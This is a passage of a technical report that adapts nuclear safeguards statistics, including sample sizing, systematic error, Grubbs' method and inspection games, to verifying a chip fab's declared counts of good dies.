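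For a 5% false alarm rate and a 95% detection rate, the formula gives 39 measurements, which become 40 after the inspectors round the number for each group. This total includes an allowance for systematic error and a safety margin for unequal falsification. For the safety margin, the manual assumes that the random part of the variance is four times as large when the operator has falsified the data. Without the safety margin, the formula gives about 17 measurements.

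The number is small because the measurements are precise. The random error of a single comparison in the feed group is about 0.12% of an item's contents, whereas the fab example assumes 2%. Nuclear inspectors get this precision by weighing a container and sending samples to a laboratory. To match this precision, inspectors in a fab would have to agree with the operator to within about one die in every 20 wafers.

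Inspectors add up the results from all seven groups, so only the uncertainty of the total matters, and each group does not need its own full sample as it would in a pass-fail check. Inspectors reduce that uncertainty most efficiently by taking more measurements in groups that contain a lot of material or have large measurement errors. The two largest groups in the uranium plant get eight measurements each. If the example fab made two chip designs on 10,000 wafers each, with equal yields and errors, 22 wafers of each design would be enough, however the operator divided the 8,000 hidden dies between the two.

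A sample sized for D can be too small to find medium defects. The feed group's share of the 40 measurements is eight, but inspectors need 96 there to find medium defects. Under the manual, they calculate both numbers for each group and use the larger.

### Why industrial sampling plans do not answer the question

Manufacturers have their own sampling plans based on measured quantities, and fabs and their customers may know these better than nuclear safeguards. The international standard ISO 3951 is the best-known example. These plans are also variables tests, but their purpose is to judge whether too many items in a batch fail to meet a specification.

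*How to Perform Acceptance Sampling by Variables, Part 2*, a guide from the statistical software company Minitab, gives a typical case. A buyer and a supplier agree that 100 defective items per million are acceptable and 400 are not. They specify a lower limit for the measured quantity and a critical distance of about 3.56 standard deviations. The buyer measures a sample and accepts the batch if the sample average is above the limit by at least the critical distance, because very few individual items should then fall below the limit.

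At the example fab, a plan of this kind might check whether too many wafers have fewer than 28 good dies. If the counts follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of wafers fall below that limit when the true average is 40, and 2.7% when it is 39.6. A customer would probably accept either rate. More importantly, the calculation doesn't use the fab's declaration, so a fab with excellent wafers and false records would pass. Inspectors could use the sampling procedures and perhaps the software, but they would have to apply them to the differences between declared and measured counts.

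### How well inspectors know their own error

These sample sizes depend on sigma, which inspectors have to estimate from earlier measurements. If they assume 2% when the true figure is 3%, they will test 44 wafers instead of the 98 they need. Their threshold will also be too low. The false alarm probability will be 14% instead of 5%, and the detection probability will be 87% instead of 95%.

Burr, Krieger and colleagues simulated this problem for nuclear inspections. In their example, the correct sample size is 22, and inspectors who use four earlier pairs of measurements to estimate the errors typically misjudge the sample size by about 13. With ten pairs from each of three to five inspection periods, which the paper describes as achievable with reasonable resources, they are typically off by around 7. Even with 500 pairs, they are still off by about 6.

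Errors that grow in proportion to an item's true value also increase the uncertainty, because large items contribute disproportionately to it. In another of the paper's examples, where the true values vary by 50%, this raises the standard deviation of D by 15%. In the fab, where good dies per wafer vary by only 15%, it would raise the random error by about 1%.

Instrument specifications are a poor substitute for paired measurements when estimating measurement error. In *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, Burr, Bonner and colleagues discuss a portable gamma-ray method for measuring uranium enrichment. Its random error was roughly 0.5% to 1% when calculated from the physics of the instrument, but 2% to 4% when estimated by comparing inspectors' and operators' values for the uranium-235 in drums of uranium oxide. The 2% assumed for a fab would therefore be at the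 better end of what nuclear inspectors achieve with this method, although counting working dies is a very different measurement.

A fab inspectorate would start with no such history. It could build one by having both sides test the same wafers before the agreement takes effect, when the operator has no declaration to protect. These trials should span several periods, with the test equipment recalibrated between them, because an error that stays constant during a period doesn't add to the scatter of that period's results.

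## Systematic error and the smallest understatement that can be detected

The sample sizes given so far leave out systematic error, which limits what D can detect no matter how many wafers the inspectors test.

### The detection floor

Suppose the fab understates each wafer by delta. The difference that inspectors find on a wafer is then delta, plus a systematic error that is the same for every wafer, plus a random error that is not. Averaging n differences divides the variance of the random error by n but leaves the systematic error unchanged. If sigma_R and sigma_S are the standard deviations of the random and systematic errors, the average difference has a variance of

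sigma_S² + sigma_R²/n

The systematic error stays the same throughout the inspection. Inspectors don't know its value, only roughly how large such errors tend to be. This typical size is expressed by sigma_S, which covers the equipment of both sides.

As before, delta must be at least z_alpha + z_beta standard deviations of the average difference:

delta ≥ (z_alpha + z_beta) × √(sigma_S² + sigma_R²/n)

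Testing more wafers shrinks sigma_R²/n towards zero, but sigma_S² remains. Even an unlimited sample can't reliably reveal an understatement below

(z_alpha + z_beta) × sigma_S

This is the detection floor. With 5% false alarms and 95% detection, it is 3.29 times sigma_S. Above the floor, the required sample size is

n = sigma_R² / ((delta / (z_alpha + z_beta))² − sigma_S²), rounded up

For the example fab, we keep sigma_R at 2% and assume sigma_S is 0.5%, or 0.2 of a good die per wafer. The floor is then about 1.65%, or 13,000 good dies a month. Detecting a 2% understatement takes 34 wafers, up from 11 without systematic error. The table gives illustrative results for other sample sizes.

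| Wafers tested | Smallest understatement detected 95% of the time, random error only | The same, with both errors | Chance of detecting a 1% understatement, with both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.98% | 2.58% | 36% |
| 44 | 0.99% | 1.92% | 53% |
| 100 | 0.66% | 1.77% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 0.21% | 1.66% | 63% |
| 20,000 | 0.05% | 1.65% | 64% |

With systematic error included, testing 44 wafers, which had seemed enough to detect a 1% understatement, would reveal it only about half the time. Testing the whole month's output raises the chance only to 64%. Very large samples do little to improve detection because systematic error accounts for at least half of the variance once the sample reaches 16 wafers.

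Inspectors who don't account for systematic error will set the threshold too low and accuse honest fabs too often. With 44 wafers and the earlier threshold of 0.2 of a die, the false alarm probability is 20% instead of 5%. Larger samples make this worse, because the threshold falls while the systematic error stays the same. If the inspectors tested all 20,000 wafers, they would accuse an honest fab 48% of the time.

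### A plutonium plant where no sample is large enough

A worked example in the IAEA's technical manual (1982) shows the same limit in a nuclear facility. The plant makes reactor fuel from mixed oxides of uranium and plutonium, and its powder feed contains 1,536 kg of plutonium. Inspectors want to detect a loss of 8 kg, about 0.5% of the feed. The systematic error of D has a standard deviation of 4.919 kg, so the 8 kg loss is only 1.626 times that standard deviation.

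At a false alarm probability of 5%, the detection probability stays near 50% even with very large samples, because the threshold has to be at least 1.645 × 4.919, or 8.1 kg. A loss of 8 kg has about an even chance of exceeding that. The manual uses 240 measurements, which give a detection probability of about 50%. To reach 95%, inspectors would have to halve the systematic error or accept a goal quantity of about 16 kg.

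In the uranium plant that needed only 40 measurements, the goal quantity of 1,500 kg is 5.07 times the systematic error, above the 3.29 threshold. This ratio is worth calculating before planning a sample, because it determines the highest detection probability that any sample can achieve. In the example fab, 10,000 dies hidden in a single month are 1.25% of output, or 2.5 times sigma_S, so the detection probability cannot exceed about 80%.

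### Errors that change and errors that stay

By combining several months of data, inspectors can detect a smaller monthly understatement than they could from one month alone, but only if the systematic error changes from month to month. The IAEA's glossary distinguishes short-term systematic error, which lasts for only part of the period analyzed, from long-term systematic error, or bias, which stays constant throughout. The classification therefore depends on the period chosen. Within a single month, an error that changes with every monthly recalibration is indistinguishable from one that never changes.

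In nuclear inspections, short-term error comes mainly from recalibrating instruments between inspection periods, according to the overview by Burr and colleagues. Suppose inspectors visit the example fab every month, both sides recalibrate before each visit, and each recalibration produces a new, independent systematic error. The average of twelve such errors has a standard deviation of 0.5% divided by √12, or 0.14%, so the floor for a year's data falls to just under 0.48%. With 44 wafers a month, the remaining random error raises the smallest detectable understatement to 0.55%.

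If the 0.5% error is all long-term, averaging twelve months does not reduce it, and the smallest detectable understatement stays at 1.65%. The annual test then has only a 63% chance of detecting an operator who understates by 1% all year. If the error were all short-term, detection would be almost certain.

In both of the IAEA manual's plants, long-term error makes up nearly 60% of the systematic variance. If the fab's errors divided in the same way, a full year of inspections would lower the smallest detectable understatement only from 1.65% to about 1.3%.

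A fixed number of hidden dies is harder to detect over a longer period. Over a year, the floor of 0.48% corresponds to about 46,000 dies, and the floor of 1.65% to about 158,000. Detecting 10,000 dies hidden over a year would require a total error of about 0.03%, or one misjudged die in every 80 wafers.

Long-term error also changes which fabs set off false alarms. Errors that are independent from month to month scatter false alarms among honest fabs, whereas a large long-term error makes the same honest fab set off the alarm repeatedly, which looks like growing evidence of guilt.

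Some errors are shared by all the wafers in a lot but differ from one lot to the next. In the plants the manual describes, the operator analyses a few samples per batch and applies the result to every container in it, so an error that was random at first becomes common to the whole batch. A fab might similarly test all 25 wafers of a lot in one session. If each lot then has its own error of 0.5%, testing the 50 wafers in two complete lots can reliably detect an understatement of about 1.5%, while testing 50 wafers from 50 different lots can detect one of slightly less than 1%. Having fabs declare only lot totals, as proposed, would therefore make small understatements harder to detect, because inspectors would have to test complete lots.

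According to the manual, frequent recalibration helps but should not be assumed to eliminate systematic error. An instrument recalibrated against the same faulty reference will reproduce the reference's error every time.

### Estimating the errors from past inspections

The IAEA derives its error estimates, which it calls performance values, largely from the differences between operators' and inspectors' results in past inspections. Each side usually measures an item only once, so nobody can directly observe how much either side's results would vary if it repeated the measurement. In 1948, the statistician Frank Grubbs published a way to estimate this variation without repeated measurements.

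Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, explain how the method works within one inspection period. The inspectors' results and the operator's results both vary because the items differ and because the measurements contain random error. The two sides' random errors are independent, so only the real differences between items make their results rise and fall together. The covariance, which measures how strongly they do so, therefore estimates the variance between items. Subtracting it from the variance of either side's results leaves an estimate of that side's random error variance.

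The IAEA manual applies this to 18 containers of uranium sludge, each measured for uranium content by two chemical methods. The two sets of results had variances of 3.43 and 5.75 and a covariance of 1.32. Subtracting the covariance from each variance leaves random error variances of 2.12 and 4.43, or standard deviations of about 1.5 and 2.1 percentage points.

The method works poorly when the items vary much more than the measurement errors, as they would in the fab. Good dies per wafer have a standard deviation of 6, while each side's random error is less than 0.6 of a die if the two sides are equally precise. With ten wafers, the standard error of the estimated variance of either side's error would be five times the true variance, and the estimate would often be negative. However, the test on D needs only the combined error of both sides, which inspectors can estimate from the scatter of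 the paired differences because the variation between wafers cancels out.

To estimate the short-term systematic error, inspectors compare the average difference in each period. These averages vary partly because of random error, and any additional variation comes from systematic errors that change between periods. A year of monthly inspections provides only twelve averages, however many wafers the inspectors test each time. Even if random error were negligible, a true sigma_S of 0.5% could easily produce an estimate compatible with any value from 0.35% to 0.85%, and so with a floor anywhere from 1.2% to 2.8%. In simulations by Bonner and colleagues, estimates of the operator's systematic error had a standard deviation of about 50% of the true value, even with ten pairs from each of five periods.

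The simulations by Burr, Krieger and colleagues, in which inspectors often misjudged the required sample size, also used a version of Grubbs' method. Each of the 100,000 runs generated a set of past paired measurements, with a systematic error of 0.5% in the inspectors' instrument, and estimated the errors from those pairs before calculating the size of the next sample. With four earlier pairs, two from each of two periods, inspectors could easily plan for 9 or 35 measurements instead of the required 22. Fifty pairs from five periods only roughly halved the typical error.

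All these estimates rely on changes between periods. A long-term error shifts every average by the same amount, so it does not affect the scatter. It appears only as a persistent difference between the two sides, just as a constant understatement would.

### A fab that has understated since the first inspection

Suppose the fab has understated good dies by 1% from the start. After a year, the inspectors see that their counts have averaged 1% more than the declared figures. They know that any two sets of test equipment disagree a little, so they conclude that theirs is more lenient and subtract 1% from all future differences. This correction cancels the understatement, so D now averages zero and the chance of an alarm is 5% a month, the same as for an honest fab.

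The correction also protects the operator later. If the operator doubles the understatement to 2%, the inspectors see only the additional 1%. If the operator stops falsifying, they see a 1% difference in the opposite direction. Under the manual, inspectors would report a large difference of that kind to the operator as a sign of a faulty measurement system, but here it could also mean that the original baseline was false.

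Even if the inspectors don't correct for the average difference, estimating their systematic error from the same data can still hide the understatement. One of the manual's methods estimates systematic error from the size of the average difference, assuming that each side's bias is random with a mean of zero. Applied to this fab, it would combine the genuine systematic error of 0.5% with the 1% understatement and give a sigma_S of about 1.1%. For a sample of 44 wafers, the inspectors would then raise their threshold to about 1.9%, which would reduce the monthly chance of detecting the understatement from 53% to 6%.

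Bonner and colleagues state that Grubbs' method does not account for falsification and is meant for data that show no evidence of it. An established nuclear inspectorate has some protection because it has experience with many similar plants, so one plant's falsified figures would stand out. A chip inspectorate would have only a few fabs to compare, perhaps all belonging to governments with the same reason to cheat.

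Joint trials before the agreement takes effect would help if the operator behaves honestly in them. But a government that expects an agreement could have the fab tighten its pass criteria before the trials, creating a harmless-looking difference of 1% that it would exploit later.

An operator who starts cheating after an honest baseline is much easier to catch. Inspectors can compare the average difference before and after any date, and a long-term bias cancels out because it is present in both. With 44 wafers a month and a short-term error of 0.5%, inspectors would have about a 91% chance of detecting a 1% understatement by comparing the six months before it started with the six months after.

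The inspectors don't need to know in advance when the falsification began. The manual recommends a CUSUM plot, which shows the running total of the differences. The points follow a straight line as long as the average difference is constant, and the line bends when the average changes. If the fab has falsified its figures from the beginning, the line has no bend.

### Reference wafers, independent instruments and outside laboratories

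Inspectors can avoid a contaminated baseline only by calibrating against something the operator doesn't control. The most direct option is a set of reference wafers with a known number of good dies. If the inspectors' equipment counts these correctly and still finds 1% more good dies than the fab declares, the inspectors' measurement bias doesn't explain the difference.

The reference must be accurate enough to reveal the instrument's error. In an example from the manual, a plutonium standard has an assigned content of 22.12%, with a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points. Twelve measurements average 22.093%, which suggests the instrument reads 0.027 points too low. The standard's uncertainty is larger than that, so the manual advises against correcting the instrument. For the fab, suppose inspectors know the content of their reference wafers to within 0.1% and test them 100 times,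 with a random error of 1.4% each time. Their remaining systematic error would be about 0.17%. If the fab's equipment had no systematic error of its own, the floor on detectable understatement would fall to 0.57%.

The fab's equipment will have some systematic error, so it should test the reference wafers too. The operator must not be able to recognise them, or it could test them honestly and falsify the rest. They must also resemble the production wafers. Burr and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors often measure items that differ substantially from those used for calibration, which can produce a separate bias for each item. If the fab supplies the reference wafers together with its own counts, the inspectors will still be relying on the fab's figures.

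As a second safeguard, inspectors can bring several test instruments that share no parts or settings with the fab's. Three instruments with independent errors of 0.5% each would have a combined error of 0.29%, giving a floor of about 0.95%, again leaving out the fab's own error. With a third set of results, inspectors can also estimate each instrument's random error without the large uncertainty that differences between wafers cause when there are only two sets. This approach requires more equipment and testing time.

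Outside laboratories would be similarly independent, but their measurements also disagree. In one of the manual's examples, four laboratories measured the plutonium content of the same 13 fuel pellet samples. Their systematic errors had an estimated standard deviation of about 0.55% of the measured value, close to the 0.5% assumed for the fab. One laboratory's average was 1.1% higher than the average of the other three.

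The manual cautions that a correction for a laboratory's bias based on a single comparison is valid only for the time of that comparison, because conditions within a laboratory change. Inspectors would do better to send each month's wafers to a different laboratory, or to divide them among several. The laboratories' separate biases would then partly average out over the year, but the fab would have to let more people see its yields.

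None of this removes an error that all the instruments and laboratories share. If they all use the same test program, and that program passes dies that the fab has good reason to reject, their counts of good dies will agree but will all be too high. The fab's criteria for a good die therefore matter as much as the precision of the equipment.

### What an alarm establishes

An alarm shows that the two sides' figures disagree, but not why. The IAEA's glossary treats a significant difference between the operator's and inspector's figures as a sign of possible diversion that requires further investigation.

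An operator who hides 1% of the good dies can produce the same declared figures, differences and values of D as an honest operator whose tester wrongly rejects 1% of them. In the plutonium example, the laboratory whose results were 1.1% above those of the other three would have looked just as suspicious in an inspection.

The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on how common falsification is. If one fab in 20 falsifies its figures, and the test has a false alarm probability of 5% and a detection probability of 95%, half of all alarms will come from honest fabs. If the detection probability is only 53%, as it is for a 1% understatement with 44 wafers, about two alarms in three will be false.

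The repeat measurement after a first alarm should not use the same calibration. Testing another 44 wafers with it changes the random error but not the systematic one, so an honest fab that set off the first alarm would set off the second about 42% of the time. If both sides recalibrate first, so that their errors are new and independent, that probability falls back to 5%. Where a long-term bias is possible, the repeat test needs different instruments or an outside laboratory.

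Suppose the difference persists and the operator blames its own tester. Both sides adjust the tester together, and the difference disappears. The tester may have been at fault, but the operator could also have been falsifying its figures and stopped, using the adjustment as cover. The declarations may be accurate from then on, but nobody knows whether 8,000 chips a month went missing before the adjustment.

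Testing the rejected dies might settle the question. If a strict tester rejected the missing good dies, they are still among the rejects and some will work when inspectors test them, whereas dies the operator diverted will be gone. At the example fab, 8,000 working dies would make up about 1.6% of the month's 488,000 declared rejects, so a random sample of about 180 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Finding none would count strongly against the operator's explanation. Finding one or two would prove less, because a careful operator could leave some working dies behind, and inspectors would need a larger sample to estimate whether all 8,000 are there. The test works only if the agreement requires the fab to keep its rejects from the start.

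## Many small falsifications or a few large ones

An operator that hides 8,000 dies a month can choose how to spread them over the wafers. It will probably know the inspection plan, because an agreement would have to specify sample sizes and alarm thresholds, and it can look for the pattern the plan is least likely to detect. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) extends the ordinary hypothesis test by treating data verification as a game between the inspector and the inspected party. It also considers inspectors who announce their strategy in advance and commit to it.

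The calculations below leave out systematic error until the end, because the choice between patterns is easier to understand without it.

### Two models of falsification

*Sampling for the Verification of Materials Balances* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Goeres, 1983) compares two ways to hide the same total amount, M. In Model A, the operator falsifies every item in a group by the same amount. In Model B, it falsifies only some of the items, each by a larger amount. The inspectors have a fixed budget of time or money and divide their measurements among the groups to maximize the detection probability they can guarantee, whatever the operator does within the model.

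Both models give D the same average, M, but D varies more in Model B. Suppose the fab's operator falsifies a share f of its N wafers, so that each falsified wafer hides M/(fN) dies. A random sample may include more or fewer of these wafers than expected. This adds

(M/N)² × (1 − f)/f

to the variance of a single difference, on top of the measurement variance sigma². If the operator falsifies every wafer equally, f is 1 and the extra term is zero. As f gets smaller, the term grows without limit.

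Extra variance helps the operator if M is above the alarm threshold, because D would usually exceed the threshold and now falls below it more often. If M is below the threshold, extra variance produces more alarms and so harms the operator. When M equals the threshold, the detection probability is 50% whatever the variance.

This is why Avenhaus and colleagues find that the operator should use Model A for small totals and Model B for large ones, switching at a detection probability of 0.5. They describe Model B as a gamble that the inspectors won't pick the few items with large falsifications.

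With 44 wafers, the example fab's threshold is a D of about 4,000 dies. An operator who wants to hide 2,000 dies a month, which is below the threshold, should therefore spread them out. D detects them 21% of the time if every wafer is short by 0.1 of a die, 22% if 2,000 wafers are each short by one die, and 27% if 250 wafers are each short by eight. An operator who wants to hide 8,000 dies is well above the threshold and should concentrate them. D detects the uniform 1% understatement more reliably than any other pattern.

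The 1983 paper applies the models to the stock of a plant in Hanau, West Germany, that made fuel from highly enriched uranium. To have a 95% chance of detecting 35 kg of missing uranium-235 with radiation measurements, inspectors need about 20 hours of measuring under Model A and 31 hours under Model B. The gap is relatively wider with chemical analyses, which are much more precise. The formulas give about 0.3 of a measurement under Model A, which in practice means one, and about four under Model B. Precise instruments leave little measurement error to average out, but inspectors still need enough samples to find the falsified items. With unlimited measurements, the two models would give the same detection probability, because the extra variance shrinks as the sample grows.

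These results assume that measurement errors are normally distributed with known variances, and the formulas allow fractional sample sizes. D is the best possible test for Model A, but for Model B the paper simply assumes that inspectors use it. In the solution for Model B, the operator falsifies half the items in each group, but the formula above shows that the fab's operator could add more variance by falsifying fewer. The paper stresses that its two models do not cover every possible falsification.

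The most important assumption for the fab is that D follows a bell curve even when the data are false. If the operator hides the 2,000 dies as 50 whole wafers, 90% of samples contain none of them, and D then has the same distribution as it would for an honest fab. Testing D detects the hidden wafers only 15% of the time, compared with 21% for the uniform understatement, although the total is well below the threshold. The advice to spread small totals therefore holds only if some other check makes it risky to hide whole wafers.

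### Planning for uneven falsification

The fourfold safety margin in the IAEA's 1982 manual is meant to cover this extra variance. The manual describes a factor of four as a reasonable upper bound, equivalent to falsifying items by about 3.5 times the standard deviation of their random error. If half the items are falsified by that much, the formula above gives a factor of 1 + 3.5²/4, or just over four.

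Allowing for the possibility that falsification increases the variance can more than double the required sample. In one version of the manual's uranium plant example, the inspectors want a 97.5% chance of detection and combine D with the plant's own material balance, which shows whether recorded inputs, outputs and stocks add up. They need 15 measurements if falsification leaves the variance unchanged and 37 if it increases the variance fourfold.

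For the fab, the same allowance raises the sample from 44 wafers to 98. The increase is less than fourfold because only falsified data have the extra variance. The threshold depends on how much D varies when the fab reports honestly, so the allowance affects only the margin above the threshold.

A factor of four is more than enough for some patterns of falsification and far too little for others. If the operator takes one die from each of 8,000 wafers, the variance of a single difference rises by a factor of 1.4. Taking eight dies from each of 1,000 wafers raises it by a factor of 5.8, and hiding 200 whole wafers by a factor of 26. With a sample of 98 wafers, D would detect the eight-die version about 92% of the time but the hidden wafers only about 65% of the time. The following results suggest that a different test would serve inspectors better than further enlarging the sample for D.

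### When D is the best test

Avenhaus, Battenberg and Falkowski (1991), in *Optimal Data Verification Tests*, examine whether inspectors could do better than D against an operator who chooses the falsification freely. They prove that D is optimal if the inspectors verify all the reported figures or only one, and for any sample size if the total falsification is low.

The case in which inspectors verify everything is the easiest to understand. The sample then contains every falsified item, so D has the same average and the same variance however the operator splits M. Any other test would do worse than D against a uniform falsification, so an operator facing that test would simply choose one. (Inspectors in this position hardly need the declaration. Avenhaus and Canty, in *On the Relevance of Reported Data for Material Balance Verification*, show that if deliberate falsification is possible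 and inspectors can verify all the data, they should draw up the balance from their own measurements and ignore the reported ones.)

With a single measurement, D is one difference scaled up, so comparing it with a threshold is the same as testing that item by itself.

Between these extremes, the proof covers only low totals. For the smallest such case, in which inspectors verify two figures out of three, the authors found strong numerical evidence that D is no longer optimal when the total is high. A likely reason is that the operator then does better to concentrate the falsification. If the sample includes a heavily falsified item, averaging its very large difference with others close to zero makes it less conspicuous.

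The fab example shows the same weakness, although verifying two of three figures is very different from testing 44 wafers out of 20,000, and numerical evidence is weaker than a proof.

### Four ways to hide 8,000 dies

The table shows how likely the inspectors are to detect the 8,000 hidden dies with 44 paired measurements. The figures are illustrative and assume, as before, a random error of 0.8 of a die per wafer. The D test has a false alarm probability of 5%. The item-by-item test raises an alarm if any wafer has at least 2.4 more good dies than the fab declared, which gives a false alarm probability of about 6%. In the last column, the inspectors apply both tests to the same measurements, with stricter thresholds that keep the overall false alarm probability at or below 5%.

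| How the operator hides the dies | D alone | Item-by-item test alone | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 of a die on every wafer | 95% | 24% | 94% |
| One die on each of 8,000 wafers (40%) | 92% | 53% | 91% |
| Eight dies on each of 1,000 wafers (5%) | 74% | 90% | 90% |
| All 40 dies on each of 200 wafers (1%) | 39% | 39% | 39% |

D is the better test in the first two rows, which repeat the earlier comparison, but the item-by-item test is clearly better for the eight-die version. A sample of 44 wafers has a 90% chance of including at least one falsified wafer, and the item-by-item test is practically certain to flag it because a difference of eight dies is ten times the random error. D often raises an alarm only if the sample includes two falsified wafers. A single one adds only 0.18 of a die to the average over 44 wafers, just under the threshold of 0.2, so D raises an alarm slightly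 less than half the time.

Neither test does well when the operator hides whole wafers, because the sample includes a hidden wafer only 36% of the time. Any hidden wafer in the sample would set off both alarms. (The table shows 39% because measurement errors set off some alarms by chance.) To improve detection, the inspectors have to check more wafers; better instruments would not help. The checks can be much cruder, as in the plan described earlier, which needs 298 pass-fail checks for a 95% chance of detection.

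Each kind of test therefore detects patterns that the others miss. Measuring a few dozen wafers accurately and averaging their differences from the declared figures reveals a small understatement spread over many wafers. Examining the same differences one by one reveals moderate falsifications. Finding wafers that were hidden entirely requires quick checks on a few hundred wafers.

### Dividing the measurements

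Under the IAEA's manual, inspectors plan separately for small, medium and gross defects. The manual notes that they could instead treat the size of the falsification as a continuous choice in a single game. In limited calculations, the two approaches appeared to produce much the same inspection plans.

The 1983 paper concludes that a distinction between attributes and variables sampling seems unnecessary, because D alone is enough to analyse Model B. For the fab, that conclusion holds only for fairly mild concentration. If half the wafers are falsified, D would still detect the 8,000 dies about 93% of the time, but if only 1% are, it would detect them 39% of the time. Inspectors could in principle close the gap by measuring about 300 wafers completely, but that would mean testing some 19,000 dies, mostly to confirm that wafers are not gross defects.

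A more efficient plan would start with the quick check. Suppose it reliably finds any wafer with more than eight undeclared good dies. The operator could stay within that limit by taking eight dies from each of 1,000 wafers, and to detect this, the inspectors would have to fully measure 60 wafers instead of 44. They would quickly check 298 wafers and fully test 60 of those, or 3,840 dies. The two tests together would give them at least a 95% chance of detecting each of the first three patterns in the table.

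The operator could still mix its methods. Its best mixture is roughly to hide 110 whole wafers (4,400 dies) and take the other 3,600 dies singly. The 298 quick checks would miss all 110 wafers about 19% of the time, and D would miss the single dies about half the time, so the operator would escape detection about 10% of the time, twice the 5% the inspectors planned for.

The manual's uranium plant example shows a similar effect. An operator who takes all 1,500 kg through gross or medium falsifications escapes detection about 5% of the time, compared with about 2% for small ones. The operator's best mixture, which raises the chance of escape to 7%, is to take 1,050 kg through gross and medium falsifications and remove the remaining 450 kg without altering any records. Inspectors could allow for mixing by planning each test for a slightly higher detection probability than they need overall.

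The 1983 paper also plots the combinations of effort on radiation measurements and chemical analyses that give the same overall detection probability. In parts of these plots, a small cut in one method requires a very large increase in the other to keep the same probability. If an inspectorate short of staff dropped most of its quick checks because they almost never find anything, the operator would know and could start hiding whole wafers.

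Where in the process the inspectors measure also matters. Reardon, Mullen and Harms (1981), in *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation*, studied a mixed plan for model plants that turn 200 to 600 tons of uranium a year into fuel. Inspectors would accurately measure a limited sample of fuel pellets before workers loaded them into rods, scan a sample of the rods, and make pass-fail checks on the finished assemblies. Given enough inspectors, the plan could detect gross defects anywhere in the plant. It could detect partial and bias defects only if they occurred before the pellets went into the rods and the sampling was close to random. Inspectors probably could not find later ones without additional measures such as surveillance. The fab has a similar dividing line when the operator cuts up the wafers, because tests on whole wafers cannot reveal that good dies disappeared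 afterwards.

### Dividing the false alarms

The quick check uses none of the 5% false-alarm allowance, because measurement error cannot plausibly explain dozens of working dies on a wafer declared a total loss. D and the item-by-item test can therefore share the full 5%.

Giving D the larger share of the 5% false-alarm allowance is better than splitting it equally. If the item-by-item test may cause false alarms in only 1% of inspections, its threshold for 44 wafers rises from 2.4 dies to 2.8, which a wafer that is short by eight dies exceeds practically every time. D can then use the remaining 4%, and its chance of detecting the uniform 1% understatement is 94%, compared with 91% if each test gets 2.5%. The "Both tests" column in the table uses this 4-to-1 split. For moderate falsifications, the main difficulty is getting a falsified wafer into the sample, and a lower threshold doesn't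 help with that.

Fine-tuning the split of false alarms further would probably gain little. The IAEA's manual compares two ways of dividing them between a test on D and a test on the plant's material balance. With equal shares of about 2.5% each, the operator's best strategy among those tabulated escapes detection 10.3% of the time. Optimising the shares, to 3.5% for D and 2.1% for the material balance, lowers that to 9.5%.

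Both sides should agree on the split before the inspections begin. If inspectors can choose which test to rely on after seeing the results, each test in effect gets the full 5%, and an honest fab faces a false alarm probability of up to 10%.

### When to expect a consistent understatement

Systematic error makes uniform understatement a better choice than it has looked so far for an operator who wants to hide 8,000 dies a month. With a systematic error of 0.5%, as assumed earlier, inspectors who test 44 wafers have to raise the threshold for D from about 4,000 dies to 7,700. The 8,000 hidden dies are barely above that threshold, and D detects them only 53% of the time, whether the operator spreads them perfectly evenly or takes single dies from 8,000 wafers.

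A systematic error of 0.2 of a die barely weakens the item-by-item test, because it is negligible compared with a difference of eight dies. The inspectors would still detect the eight-die version about 90% of the time, and the quick checks would still find whole hidden wafers 95% of the time. An operator facing all these tests does best to take single dies from as many wafers as possible.

The 1983 paper suggests that cases with a detection probability below 50% may be irrelevant, in which case the operator would always choose Model B. These cases are highly relevant to the fab, because systematic error can keep the detection probability near or below 50% however many wafers the inspectors test. They also include the patient operator, who hides fewer dies per month. With both kinds of error, hiding 2,000 dies a month, spread over the whole output, would trigger an alarm about 11% of the time,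 not much more than the 5% for an honest fab, and would add up to 24,000 dies in a year.

The operator can also blame a consistent 1% understatement on a strict tester. That excuse is much less convincing if a wafer has eight more working dies than the fab declared while its neighbours match their declarations.

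## Die counts and yields as measured quantities

An operator can plausibly blame strict testing for a low count of good dies, but not for a low count of gross dies. The chip's layout fixes the number of gross dies on a wafer, so anyone with a good camera can check it. The number of good dies comes from an electrical test whose limits the operator sets, and two honest parties can get different results from the same wafer.

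### Gross dies

For each chip design, the fab keeps a map of the wafer that lists the position of every die. Course slides by Baas, of the University of California, Davis, give a standard formula for estimating how many dies fit:

gross dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)²/A − πd/√(2A)

A wafer of diameter d holds about πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A) whole dies of area A. For a 300 mm wafer and an 800 square millimetre die, the first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's, or 88.4. The second term approximates the number of dies lost at the edge, where the circle cuts them off. It is the wafer's circumference, 942 mm, divided by the 40 mm diagonal of a square die of this size, or 23.6. The difference is 64.8, so about 64 whole dies fit.

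The formula for gross die per wafer is too rough for an inspection on its own. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (De Vries, 2005) compared several versions with exact counts and supplied coefficients that make them accurate enough. It also found that the mean of the die's width and height accounts for the effect of die shape. The formula also needs the diameter of the usable area. If the fab leaves the outermost 3 mm of the wafer unused, the estimate drops from 64 to 61 dies, a change several times larger than a 1% understatement.

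Inspectors can photograph a finished wafer and count the dies. The count has practically no error and applies to every wafer with the same layout, so one photograph would expose a fab that declared 63 dies per wafer instead of 64. At the example fab, that understatement would hide 20,000 gross dies a month, about 12,500 of them good if the hidden position has an average yield.

An attributes test is therefore enough for gross die counts. The operator's best option for understating this count would be to print a fuller layout on only a few wafers. Inspectors could look for this by photographing the 298 wafers they already pick for quick checks. They should also check any position the operator describes as a test structure rather than a chip.

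### What makes a die good

At wafer test, fine needles touch the contact pads of each die while a machine applies signals and compares the responses with set limits. The tester maps the good and bad dies, and the manufacturer uses this map to decide which dies to package, according to Electronic Design's *Measurement Repeatability Key to Probe-Card Metrology*. Fabs also sort dies into bins, which are numbered categories for each grade of working chip and each type of failure. Inspectors can repeat the test on the same wafer and compare the two maps, so the number of good dies is well suited to a variables test and to D.

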